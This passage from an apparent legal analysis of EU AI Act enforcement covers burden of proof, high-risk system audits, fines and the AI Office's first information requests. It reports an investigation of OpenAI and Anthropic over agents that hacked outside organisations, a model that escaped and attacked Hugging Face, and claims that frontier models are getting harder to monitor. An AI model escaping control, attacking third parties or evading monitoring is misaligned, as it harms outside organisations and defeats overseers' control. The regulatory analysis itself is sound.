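The first point carries over easily. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good reason to ask about OpenAI's tests, but it does not prove that they fell below the state of the art. The requirement to examine the substance should carry over too. If a court must look at what an organisation's security actually did, a well-written Model Report cannot make up for a poor evaluation. An outside evaluator's favourable report would be useful evidence, but not conclusive.

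The burden of proof carries over less well to the AI Act. The Court based it on GDPR provisions that require organisations to demonstrate compliance. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems in Article 16 and a limited one for non-signatories in Article 55(2), but none for signatories. The Bulgarian case was also a claim for compensation. When the Commission imposes a large fine, EU courts apply the presumption of innocence, so the company gets the benefit of any real doubt.

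| Provider | What the provider has to show | What the authority has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider that signed the Code | That it followed the Code, if it relies on it | A breach of the Act, and fault |
| Model provider that did not sign | That its own means are adequate | That they were not, and fault |
| High-risk provider that follows a harmonised standard | That it followed the standard | That the system still breaches a requirement |
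| High-risk provider without a standard | That the system meets the requirements | Reasons to reject that evidence |

### High-risk systems

For most high-risk systems, the investigator will be a national market surveillance authority. From December 2027, it could ask the hypothetical CV-screening company for its technical documentation and require it to demonstrate that its tool meets Articles 9 to 15. The authority could also test the tool with its own CVs. It could ask for the source code only if the documents and tests were not enough to show whether the tool complied. Under the Commission's 2025 regulation on the scientific panel, member states' authorities can also request the panel's support.

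If the authority finds a breach, the company normally has at most 15 working days to correct it. After that the authority can restrict the tool or take it off the national market, and other member states and the Commission can object. The company can also be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. The CV-screening company, with a turnover of €8 million, could be fined at most €240,000, so losing its market would probably be the greater threat.

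National fines under Article 99 may require fault, even though the article lists intention and negligence only among the factors for setting the amount. The GDPR is drafted in a similar way, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* the Court still required fault for a fine.

Before some systems reach the market, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products, examines the provider's documents and can demand more evidence or run its own tests. At this stage the provider has to convince the notified body, which can refuse a certificate or later withdraw it but can't impose fines. A certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and five for products. It is decent evidence of the state of the art when it is issued, but weaker evidence by its final year.

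### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. The lawyer Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date seems more reliable because he represents providers and gives the letters' title, "Simple request for information".

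It is not entirely clear whether a company has to answer a "simple" request for information. Mondaq calls requests for information legally binding, but adds that for AI systems a company need not answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false or misleading answer. For models, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* makes no such distinction and allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. A model provider that ignored a simple request would be taking a considerable risk.

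Some of these requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On 6 November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were involved, and how the companies had changed their practices (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that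 new frontier models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. This goes further than the text, since Article 55 does not mention outside experts and recital 114 mentions external testing only as one option, "as appropriate". The commitment to external testing is in the Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. If the AI Office treated it as an obligation under the Act for every provider, Meta, which has not signed the Code, could reasonably object.

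By early December the Commission had not announced any infringement findings or fines under these rules. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations may follow.

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

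The Commission's position suits the Act's purpose, since a model that attacks outside companies is no longer confined to research. It is harder to reconcile with the wording, because an escaped model hasn't been "placed on the market" in the ordinary sense. The Commission would have an easier case if the model, or an earlier version, was already on sale. It could then argue that the incident revealed a risk in a product the Act plainly covers, and ask why the provider's evaluations had missed it.

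The AI Office also needs enough people to check what companies tell it. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The safety chapter's drafters had wanted 100. In November, several civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify them. Proving that a provider used an inferior test will usually require running the better one, which for a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and several weeks.
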